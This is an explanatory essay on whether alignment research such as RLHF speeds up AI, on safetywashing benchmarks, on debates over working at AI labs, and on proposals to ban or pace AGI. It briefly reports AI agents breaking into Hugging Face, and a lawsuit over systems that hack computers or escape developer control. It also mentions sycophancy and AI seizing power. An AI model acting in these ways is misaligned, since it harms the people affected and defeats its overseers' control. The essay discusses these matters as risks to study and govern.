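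Earlier chatbots had often been offensive, and Nielsen writes that RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media to see it as a major improvement. ChatGPT became one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history and helped start a race to build superintelligence. If that race makes a catastrophe more likely, safety researchers contributed to the risk by inventing RLHF.

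### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

Christiano still stands behind the research. He argues that a field has to solve its basic problems before it can get far with harder ones, and that few people will listen to a warning about what RLHF can't fix until someone has tried it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, build on the same techniques.

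He also thinks the acceleration was small. He says that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that somebody would have developed RLHF before long. In a later footnote, he makes a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. (The figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.) He doubts that anyone should try to slow AI down by keeping it useless, which he compares to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public turns against them.

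Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

Christiano thought other differences mattered more. ChatGPT was an assistant for ordinary users rather than a tool for developers, it was easy to try, and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He accepted that one could reasonably call OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT very destructive, but he wouldn't count it as $10 billion of extra investment. Comparisons he had seen between an OpenAI model trained by imitation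 and a later one trained with RLHF also suggested a real but modest difference. The 85% preference for InstructGPT that Ouyang and colleagues measured doesn't contradict this, because the contractors were comparing it with a model that had neither kind of training.

The two estimates are closer than they sound. In the same discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of one year's spending. If progress were proportional to spending, a one-time addition of that size would bring AGI forward by one to three weeks. The effect would be much larger only if ChatGPT started a lasting race in which companies spent more every year than they otherwise would have. ChatGPT probably did start such a race, but RLHF was only one of several causes.

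Christiano's claim that somebody else would have developed RLHF also weakens his case, because much of the benefit, like the harm, would then have happened anyway. He can answer that the early start gave safety researchers a few more years to study the method and its faults, but that is a smaller benefit than having made AI systems better behaved.

### Is alignment research product development?

In *The Artificiality of Alignment* (The Gradient, 2023), Jessica Dai argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". She points out that companies used focus groups to learn what people like long before they used reinforcement learning to do it. She doubts it is a coincidence that the main alignment methods are so good for building products.

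Dai also thinks these methods produce chatbots that sound good without being good. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both named her Mei and made her shy, studious and diligent. Their training had taught them not to use racial slurs, but it hadn't removed the stereotype. Even the written principles that Anthropic used to train Claude called for choosing the answer that *indicated* good goals, which a model could give without having such goals.

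The overlap between alignment research and commercially useful work is less suspicious than Dai suggests. People want AI systems to do what they intend, so almost any method that achieves this will help to sell the systems. Good brakes also help to sell cars and let people drive faster, but they still prevent crashes. Dai's point about appearances is more serious, because a method that only improves how a model sounds could sell very well and do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. She wants people to stop assuming that improving a chatbot's manners also helps humanity survive, but she doesn't want them to stop doing alignment research.

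Nielsen goes further and thinks an extra person should almost never work on alignment, because he sees it as "a form of market-supplied safety". By this he means that companies will pay for it because their customers, governments and the media want well-behaved AI. The market doesn't supply other kinds of safety, such as keeping dangerous technologies from spreading. In his view, many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have also raised the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though he says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

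These two claims don't fit together well. If companies would pay for the research anyway, they can replace a researcher who leaves, and AGI arrives at about the same time. That is a good reason to work on something more neglected, but it also means that most individual researchers have done little harm. Nielsen could reply that the researchers did harm as a group, and that a few, like Christiano, were hard to replace. The end of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team also suggests that his description fits some alignment research much better than the rest.

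Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a harder case. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025), Joe Rogero worries that researchers who understood how neural networks work could use that knowledge to make the networks more efficient. Other critics compare the field to the Apollo program, which the US government funded generously when moon rockets had a lot in common with missiles that could reach Soviet cities. They suspect that companies fund interpretability for similar reasons, whatever the researchers intend.

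Defenders answer that nobody has yet used interpretability to make a major advance in capabilities that wouldn't have happened without it. They say researchers like the field because its projects are well defined and give quick results, and that company leaders find RLHF far more attractive than interpretability. Critics reply that interpretability's effect may be too diffuse to trace, like that of a good mathematics textbook, which improves its readers' work without leading to any particular discovery.

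The defenders have the better evidence so far, because critics have trouble finding a clear example. But even some defenders expect interpretability to help with capabilities once it works well, because a machine is easier to improve when you can see what is going wrong inside it. The research will probably become more useful both for safety and for speeding up AI at the same time.

### Safetywashing

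Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" in 2022, modelling it on the environmental term "greenwashing". One of his examples was a company that wanted to train AI to use all the world's software tools and described this as the safest path to general intelligence. Its argument, as he understood it, was that the work involved collecting feedback about people's preferences.

Greenwashing and safetywashing can both do some good. Scholl guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse towels help the environment slightly, even though hotels would care less if water were free. The harm comes from what people believe as a result. A regulator may think a problem is under control, and an idealistic engineer may take a job believing it will make AI safer.

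Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the problem in *Safetywashing*. They suspected that many safety benchmarks (standard tests) really measured how capable a model was. If so, a company could build a larger model, get higher safety scores and announce progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, including school mathematics and medical exam questions. They put the scores on the same scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, so they treated it as a general capabilities score. They then ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the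 order is identical, zero means the rankings are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (a language model grades answers to 80 questions) with capabilities | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (users vote for the better of two answers) with capabilities | 62.1% |
| Capability tests with one another, on average | 67.5% |
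| What Ren and colleagues count as low | below 40% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were common tests of alignment with human preferences, which is what RLHF trains for. Their scores correlated with capability about as strongly as ordinary capability tests correlate with one another. Their correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same as those with capability, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena.

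*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the same work, reports that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, including tests of truthfulness. Tests of social bias and of resistance to deliberate attacks correlated much less. More capable models did worse on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and on withholding knowledge useful for weapons. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on properties that don't improve on their own as models grow.

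A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If larger models are more truthful, their users benefit, though safety research shouldn't get the credit. The study shows that capability raises alignment scores, whereas the complaint about RLHF is that alignment work raises capability, or at least sales. So Ren and colleagues give good support to the charge of safetywashing but very little to the charge that alignment research speeds up AI.

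Their models are old now, and later results are more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behavior are safe or unsafe. Under one scoring method, R-Judge results had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. When the researchers counted only how often a model correctly recognized safe behavior, the correlation was 0.16. So whether the benchmark appears to measure capability can depend on how the answers are scored.

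A program that answers "unsafe" every time, without reading anything, gets an official R-Judge score of 0.69, which is better than five of the 21 real models with valid results. Wang and colleagues also found that an apparent trade-off in their early data disappeared when they included more models. With seven models, those that did well on one benchmark tended to do badly on another, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

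*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those for the same capability usually rank models in a similar order, while those for the same safety property often don't. This may be because a word like "bias" covers several things. Another reason for caution, from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), is that safety depends on what a model could do in the wrong hands. GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 was too weak to help anyone design a weapon.

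A company that wants to look safe can therefore choose from many scores, and outsiders have no reliable number to check them against.

### Adding acceleration to the formula

The formula for the value of alignment research assumed that the research changes only a, the chance that AGI is aligned if somebody builds it. If it also changes q, the chance that somebody builds AGI, the formula needs another term. For small changes, the effect of the research is roughly

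(rise in a) × q × [gU + (1 − g)M − C] + (rise in q) × [a × (gU + (1 − g)M) + (1 − a) × C]

The first term is the benefit from before. The second is the rise in q multiplied by the average value of a future with AGI. That value is negative if the risk of disaster from AGI outweighs its benefits.

In the earlier example, q was 0.8, aligned AGI was worth 14.5 on average and misaligned AGI was worth −100. If a is 0.5, adding a percentage point to a raises expected value by 0.916. A future with AGI is then worth 7.25 − 50 = −42.75 on average, so adding a percentage point to q lowers expected value by 0.4275. Alignment research therefore does more harm than good if each point it adds to a also adds more than about 2.1 points (0.916 / 0.4275) to q.

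That limit depends heavily on how likely alignment already is.

| Chance that AGI is aligned | Effect of one more point of q | Research does harm if a one-point rise in a raises q by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.771 | 1.2 points |
| 50% | −0.4275 | 2.1 points |
| 80% | −0.084 | 10.9 points |
| 90% | +0.0305 | no limit |

People who are pessimistic about alignment should therefore worry most about speeding AI up. This helps explain why some people who think AI will probably kill everyone are among the harshest critics of alignment research at AI companies.

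A rise in q can also do only limited harm, because q can't go above 100%. Even if alignment research as a whole made AGI certain, which is roughly the worst case, on the same numbers it would still be worth doing if it raised the chance of alignment from 50% to above about 57.5%.

All these inputs are invented. Nobody has measured how much any piece of alignment research raises a or q, let alone the ratio between them, and the benchmark studies suggest that measuring this would be very hard.

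The formula also leaves out time. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about when AGI will arrive, not whether it will, and an earlier arrival does harm mainly by leaving less time to prepare. Suppose that everyone else's work raises the chance of alignment by three points a year. A project that brings AGI forward by a year then has to add more than three points to be worthwhile, while one that brings it forward by three days has to add only about 0.025 points. If Christiano's guess about RLHF is roughly right, the method didn't have to help much to be worthwhile.

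Two forum posts describe other ways safety research might backfire. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that some dangerous systems, such as a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, never reach the market because they fail too often to be profitable. Research that fixed the common failures but not the rare, catastrophic ones could bring such a system to market.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* starts from the fact that companies can ignore safety research unless a law makes them use it. Cautious companies adopt the new methods and slow down, while reckless ones don't, so a reckless company is more likely to end up in the lead. This is plausible for methods that take extra time or money. But it can't be true of RLHF if, as critics say, RLHF makes the companies that use it more competitive. Regulation would help with methods that slow companies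 down, because every company would have to use them. With methods that make companies more competitive, the worry is the overall pace of AI, and requiring every company to use them wouldn't reduce it.

### Should safety researchers work at AI companies?

Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) applies these arguments to jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ellen gives four reasons against taking one. Safety researchers can't keep up with engineers who are making the systems larger and more complicated. The researchers' results help build products. Competition pushes companies to move staff to commercial work, and long hours among well-paid colleagues make it hard to think independently. A serious-looking safety team also helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

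The last reason is about legitimacy. Ellen criticized 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, for listing jobs at these companies on its job board. Some of the jobs, such as IT support, had little to do with safety, and Ellen complained that many readers would click through to apply without seeing the organization's warnings. A respected charity was in effect recommending the companies to people who wanted to make the world better.

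A representative of 80,000 Hours replied that such a job could be the best career step for some people, even if it wasn't in safety. The organization has since become more cautious. Its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) warns that some roles may be extremely harmful and tells readers to be willing to leave. A 2024 post with the same title announced a revised version of the guide. It summed up the organization's view as "it's complicated" and said that events over the previous year had increased its concern.

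Another participant replied to Ellen that if a careful person turns down the job, the company will hire someone less careful. People in an organization tend to adopt each other's beliefs, so a company with many worried employees will take the danger more seriously. The participant thought this might even justify working on capabilities, since managers may more easily dismiss a warning from the safety department than one from an engineer who builds the product.

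Rogero points out that this argument works only if the new employee is no better than the alternative hire at making AI more powerful, but noticeably better at making it safer. He doubts that individuals can do much for safety inside these companies. Someone who hopes to raise the alarm at a critical moment will probably lack access to the most important information, will get only one chance, and may wait too long for evidence that outsiders would find convincing. He recommends working on policy or at independent research groups such as METR.

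Rogero may be too pessimistic about warnings from inside AI companies. The resignations and dismissals of 2024 and 2026 got a lot of attention, partly because the people involved had worked there. But those people achieved most of what they did by speaking publicly, which employees can't easily do without losing their jobs.

In *Safety researchers should take public stance* (2025), Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau write that many people who join AI companies to reduce the danger would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race, but don't say so publicly. They argue that this silence makes an agreement harder to reach, because each government and company is waiting for signs that others would cooperate. It also lets the companies appear to have the approval of the people who worry most. Bagiński and Buteau compare this to the nuclear arms race, in which a country could keep building weapons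 while stating clearly that it would rather everyone stopped. They ask researchers inside the companies to state their preference for a ban just as clearly, and they ask others to be skeptical of the motives of those who won't.

Several employees replied to the post. One, who works on capabilities at Anthropic, called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and thought a global moratorium of a few decades would be a substantial improvement. Even so, this employee expected to do more good than harm by increasing Anthropic's influence. An OpenAI employee was happy to speed up AI and would support a ban only on dangerous superintelligence.

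Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, declined the request. He thought a ban had no realistic political chance and that campaigning for one would reduce his influence inside the company. He doubted a handful of safety researchers would persuade governments that hadn't listened to Geoffrey Hinton. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, could be persuaded to publicly ask everyone, including their own company, to stop.

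His critics replied that a company that won't let its researchers say such things is using them for safetywashing. They also argued that politicians notice the silence and take it as a sign that the danger isn't real. Nanda answered that large companies are too disorganized for their press policy to reveal much about how they will treat safety.

Later events support each side a little. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 showed that far more employees will speak together in public than one might have guessed from this exchange. But they didn't ask for a ban, so Nanda's prediction about that stronger demand may still be right. Judging by the number of signatures, a moderate statement also seems much less risky for an employee when hundreds of colleagues sign it too.

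Nielsen offers a simpler test for choosing what to work on. He asks whether the work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds up the rest of society, especially its ability to govern AI and defend itself. By this test, improving a chatbot's answers is a poor choice, and testing models for a government is a good one. Publishing interpretability research falls in between, because outsiders can use the results to check models and companies can use them to improve models.

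The test is a useful guide to where one more person is needed, but work that fails it isn't necessarily harmful. If a company is about to build AGI, a researcher there who keeps the AGI from seizing power does a great deal for the rest of society, even though the company benefits too. Hardly any work passes the test completely. Nielsen admits he struggles with this, because work on governance and defense increasingly requires AI tools, and using them probably strengthens the companies that make them.

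## What is the case for not building AGI at all?

For people who think AGI would be very dangerous, not building it is a simpler option than making it safe. They disagree about how long to hold off.

Hardly anyone argues that AGI should never be built. H.F., a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, came close in a post asking why people couldn't accept a world in which humans remain the dominant species for over 10,000 years, nobody develops AGI, and everyone dies within about a century of being born. H.F. pointed out that even Yudkowsky, who called in 2023 for a shutdown of advanced AI development, wouldn't go that far. In January 2024, H.F. added that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic.

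Most opponents would lift a ban eventually. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares oppose building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, as do the tens of thousands of people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence in late 2025. Nate Sharpe's *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (2025) makes a similar case for waiting to build AGI until people are confident it is a good idea.

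Others would keep building AGI, but more slowly. They include Dario Amodei, the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who called for "responsible pacing" in September 2026.

### Reasons to refuse

The argument that has persuaded the most people is that the worst outcome would be irreversible. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. A ban can make sense even to someone much less certain than they are. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%. Governments already strictly regulate nuclear power to prevent accidents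 that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

If waiting proves too cautious, people can still build AGI later, but if they build it and lose control, they may not get another chance. This is a good reason to wait while waiting makes AGI safer, but it doesn't support waiting forever. A permanent ban could even count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's standards, since it might permanently deprive humanity of most of what it could have achieved.

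Another argument is about consent. The forum essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* has three main steps.

1. Building AGI puts everyone's life at risk, and most people would consider that aggression even if the builders meant well.
2. An aligned AGI would still change the world in ways that many people don't want, because it would carry out its makers' values.
3. Countries that feel threatened may therefore attack the project whether or not its makers have solved alignment.

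The essay compares the first step to grabbing a short-sighted person in an alley, drugging them and correcting their eyesight. A good result wouldn't make up for taking away the choice. For the second step, it describes a hypothetical developer about to switch on an aligned AGI. All eight billion people on Earth file past, and each may shoot the developer to prevent it. The essay's guess is that the developer would be dead before the hundredth person had passed.

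That test is too strict, because it gives everyone in the world a veto. If only one person in a thousand would shoot, the developer would have less than a 0.01% chance of surviving the first ten thousand visitors, and the developer of a new vaccine might do no better. Industrialization also changed the lives of people who never agreed to it, and few of their descendants want to reverse it. But factories needed workers, who could bargain for a share of the gains, whereas AGI might not need anyone. A fairer test would be whether most people agree after hearing about the risks. Getting that agreement is a political task, which alignment research can't accomplish. If the third step is right, success at alignment could even make a war more likely, since rivals have more to fear from an AGI that reliably obeys its owner.

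H.F. argues that human life doesn't need such a transformation. Some signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence agree, at least about superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary". H.F.'s argument is the only one so far that could justify a permanent ban, because better safety or more public support wouldn't answer it. It is also the hardest to ask other people to accept, since someone with motor neurone disease may not be content with the human condition as it is, even if a healthy person is. H.F.'s imagined world also rules out much more than AGI, including any large extension of life by other means, but someone could reject AGI and still hope that biologists find a treatment for ageing.

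### Have people refused a technology before?

Sharpe gives five examples of restraint in response to people who say AGI is inevitable because nobody can stop a useful technology. Sharpe acknowledges that the examples are imperfect.

| Agreement or norm | What people gave up | How well it fits AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Poorly. Tests moved underground and the arms race continued |
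| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Poorly. Armed satellites are fairly easy to detect |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Developing and stockpiling biological weapons | Partly. Cheating is hard to detect, as it may be with AI, but the weapons had no commercial value |
| Asilomar conference (1975) | Some experiments with recombinant DNA, until scientists had safety guidelines | Partly. It was a pause with conditions, but scientists organized it themselves |
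| Bans on human cloning (from the late 1990s) | Cloning people | Partly. The norm has held, but most people found the idea repellent from the start |

These cases show that restraint is possible, which is enough for Sharpe to reject inevitability, but they are much weaker evidence that people would give up AGI. None of them required companies to abandon a product that investors think is worth trillions of dollars. Despite signing the convention and having other powerful weapons, the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program. Four of the five cases also date from 1963 to 1975, which may have been an unusually good period for such agreements. Sharpe also warns that a country that gives up technology on its own may fall behind, as Japan did under the Tokugawa shoguns.

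Asilomar is probably the most useful model for a conditional ban. The scientists there stopped certain experiments, agreed on precautions and then carried on. It's a poor model for a permanent ban, because they always meant to resume.

Sharpe wants governments to agree in advance on which warning signs should trigger a worldwide pause, rather than pause all frontier AI immediately. The essay calls an immediate pause infeasible and "not quite warranted just yet", partly because a pause that achieved nothing would make people less willing to try another. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and governments had no such agreement to apply. In September 2026, Andrea Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* urged governments to prohibit superintelligence immediately instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Miotti founded ControlAI, a group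 that campaigns against superintelligence.

### What opponents of AGI ask for

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and five Nobel laureates (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

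The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, says this isn't a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. How much it differs from a ban in practice depends on how hard the conditions are to meet. The statement doesn't define consensus or buy-in, so one signatory could expect the prohibition to last three years and another a hundred.

The statement also doesn't prohibit AGI. Hardin describes superintelligence as AI that could outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. The note that accompanies the statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes companies' goal as AI that significantly outperforms everyone at *essentially all* cognitive tasks. A system that beat every human at two thirds of cognitive tasks would be illegal only under Hardin's description.

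The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95% may include people who were unsure or who wanted both regulation and a race. The 64% figure is still good evidence that the idea is popular, though the institute paid for the poll while campaigning for the prohibition.

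*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) has the broader aim of keeping humans in charge of AI. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. These organizations have little in common with MIRI, and many have reasons to resist AI that are unrelated to extinction, such as protecting their members' jobs.

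Some of the declaration's supporters have since gone to court. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful under California's Unfair Competition Law:

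- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. They rely heavily on statements by company leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". This makes it harder to dismiss such warnings as just advertising, because they could cost the companies a lot of money when opponents quote them in court.

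No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November. The hacking complaint has the clearest factual support, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both described such incidents themselves. The complaint about developing AGI would be much harder for a judge to uphold, because it concerns something that hasn't yet harmed anyone. Even a complete victory would bind only these companies, so their foreign competitors could keep developing AGI.

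### A treaty in detail

Scher and colleagues have drafted a more ambitious proposal, an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the number of calculations developers could use to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed |

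The upper limit is about a quarter of the calculations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars, but nobody could train a new general model at the scale companies now consider normal.

Governments would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would need around four years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, so a small company with a few chips couldn't break the main rule quickly.

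The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They propose it anyway because better methods have been cutting the calculations needed for a given level of capability to about a third every year. If that continued, in a little over four years a model that now takes 10²⁴ calculations to train would take fewer than 10²², and developers could train it secretly. Eventually an ordinary computer might be enough. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor them through interviews and whistleblowers.

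They suggest that governments keep the ban until four conditions are met. Alignment researchers would need a record, over several years, of solving the problems they work on. Experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work for superintelligence. Strong controls would have to be in place against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Any further development would have to take place in a cautious project under global monitoring. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

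### Would rivals build it anyway?

The most common objection to a ban is that somebody else will build AGI. Scher and colleagues accept that one country can't do much alone. They estimate that an American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China would probably gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it in other countries.

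Many people conclude that their own country should race to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply by examining the incentives of two rival countries. They express these incentives as numbers but intend only their order to matter.

| How a country sees the race | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
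| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After also doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither raced than that both did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a race between two countries because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war. For example, AI might find a rival's missile submarines, and a country that feared losing its ability to retaliate would have a reason to strike early. They also assign a lower value to racing alone because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Dominance might require AI far ahead of the loser's, and the loser could catch up by stealing the winner's model. They doubt that any leading company could stop a determined government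 from stealing its model.

These changes alone don't remove the incentive to race. In the bottom row, racing is just as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The case against racing also depends on a country's choice affecting its rival's. If the rival is certain to race when this country does, racing is worth 1 in the bottom row. Holding back is worth more than that as long as the chance of the rival racing anyway is less than two in three. With the numbers in the top row, that chance would have to be less than one in three. The numbers are only illustrative, but in both cases holding back can make sense even if a country doesn't trust its rival completely.

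The incentives change again if a race is more likely to end in extinction than in victory for either side. Each country would then be better off losing than having both race, and holding back would never be the worse choice. This assumes that a rival racing alone would be more careful, since a reckless one could still kill everyone.

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought there was no real race to AGI yet. They noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and that researchers still moved freely between countries. They also cited a study that found no good evidence that China was racing. The politics looked worse by the autumn of 2026. At the UN in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and China had already dismissed the idea of a slowdown. But 22 countries declared that same week that AI must stay under human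 control. A treaty may still be possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union reached several while deeply distrusting each other, but it is now harder to rely on a rival to respond to restraint.

Another way to discourage a rival is to threaten its data centers. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues propose a balance of threats called mutual assured AI malfunction. A country that tried to build superintelligence could expect sabotage, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the threats could buy time but would also risk nuclear war, especially if better security left missiles as the only option. The threats might also stop working as developers came to need fewer chips.

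### Cheating, and the price of a ban

A treaty is much less useful if countries can cheat without anyone noticing. Sharpe expects compliance to be far harder to check than it was for missile silos. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because advanced AI depends on thousands of expensive, specialized chips that very few companies can make. In this respect AI resembles nuclear weapons, which need rare materials, more than biological weapons, which a small laboratory can produce.

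But the chips are already spread around the world, and governments would have to find them. Scher and colleagues expect countries to doubt each other's reports, so their plan relies on spies, inspections and records of electricity use. It also assumes training will keep needing a lot of computing power. They warn that the technical situation could get worse if governments delay the agreement. If AI progress has sped up as much as Amodei believes, the plan may already be harder to carry out.

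Scher and colleagues acknowledge that all this monitoring could help an authoritarian government. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control it. That is reasonable if you expect superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is a century away would be accepting new surveillance to prevent a remote danger.

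People would also die if a ban delayed cures, as Bostrom emphasizes in his models of when to launch superintelligence. Opponents of AGI reply that tool AI could provide many of the same cures. Even if it can't, the objection is strongest against a permanent ban. A five-year ban would deprive far fewer people of treatment, and it could save more lives than it lost if researchers used the time well. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They are asking people who are old or ill now to accept a large share of the harm from a much longer ban, and they should probably say so more directly.

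### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei has set out one of the most detailed plans for slowing down of any AI company head. Anthropic was already considering the idea in June 2026, when it said it would spend the next few months asking governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Some skeptics saw this as a business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

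The plan that Amodei published in September has three steps, which companies and governments wouldn't have to take strictly in order.

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its models and training methods. The evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents, much as bank supervisors work inside some banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
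3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic has committed itself only to the first step. The second needs help from governments because companies that agree to slow down may break the law. Bot Mutiny reports that by mid-November, a separate lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The same companies also faced a lawsuit for refusing to stop.

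Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress "will still seem fast". He hopes to gain a year or two for alignment research without giving up the American lead, but those aims may conflict. If China is six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate, and doesn't slow down too, American companies can delay their progress by only six months before it catches up. If they worked at half speed instead of stopping, they would keep their lead for a year but make six months' worth of progress, so the delay would still be six months. To gain a year or two and stay ahead, they would need a larger lead or an agreement with China, which is the hardest part of the plan.

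People who want a prohibition have other complaints. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomes calls for pacing but thinks the situation requires more. He wants every country to require licenses before companies develop or release AI systems, hold companies liable for harm and their executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt the most dangerous capabilities, and exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

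The clearest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Aguirre wants to stop it, while Amodei thinks companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all", which leaves them to judge whether they are being careful enough. A license would require a company to prove that a system was safe before building it. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators could report that a system was dangerous, but his first step doesn't give them the power to stop it.

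Amodei's plan has the advantage that a company can start it immediately, as Anthropic has. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty doesn't yet have enough political support. They propose beginning with transparency and confidence-building, which is close to Amodei's first step, so the two camps could work together for some time before they had to settle whether to stop.

### What alignment research is for under a ban

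If nobody ever builds AGI, there is little reason to learn how to align it. Research on existing systems would still be useful, since chatbots that invent facts cause problems whether or not AGI is built. Some work on aligning AGI would also be sensible, because a supposedly permanent ban might fail. But someone who trusted the ban would spend most of the funding on enforcing it.

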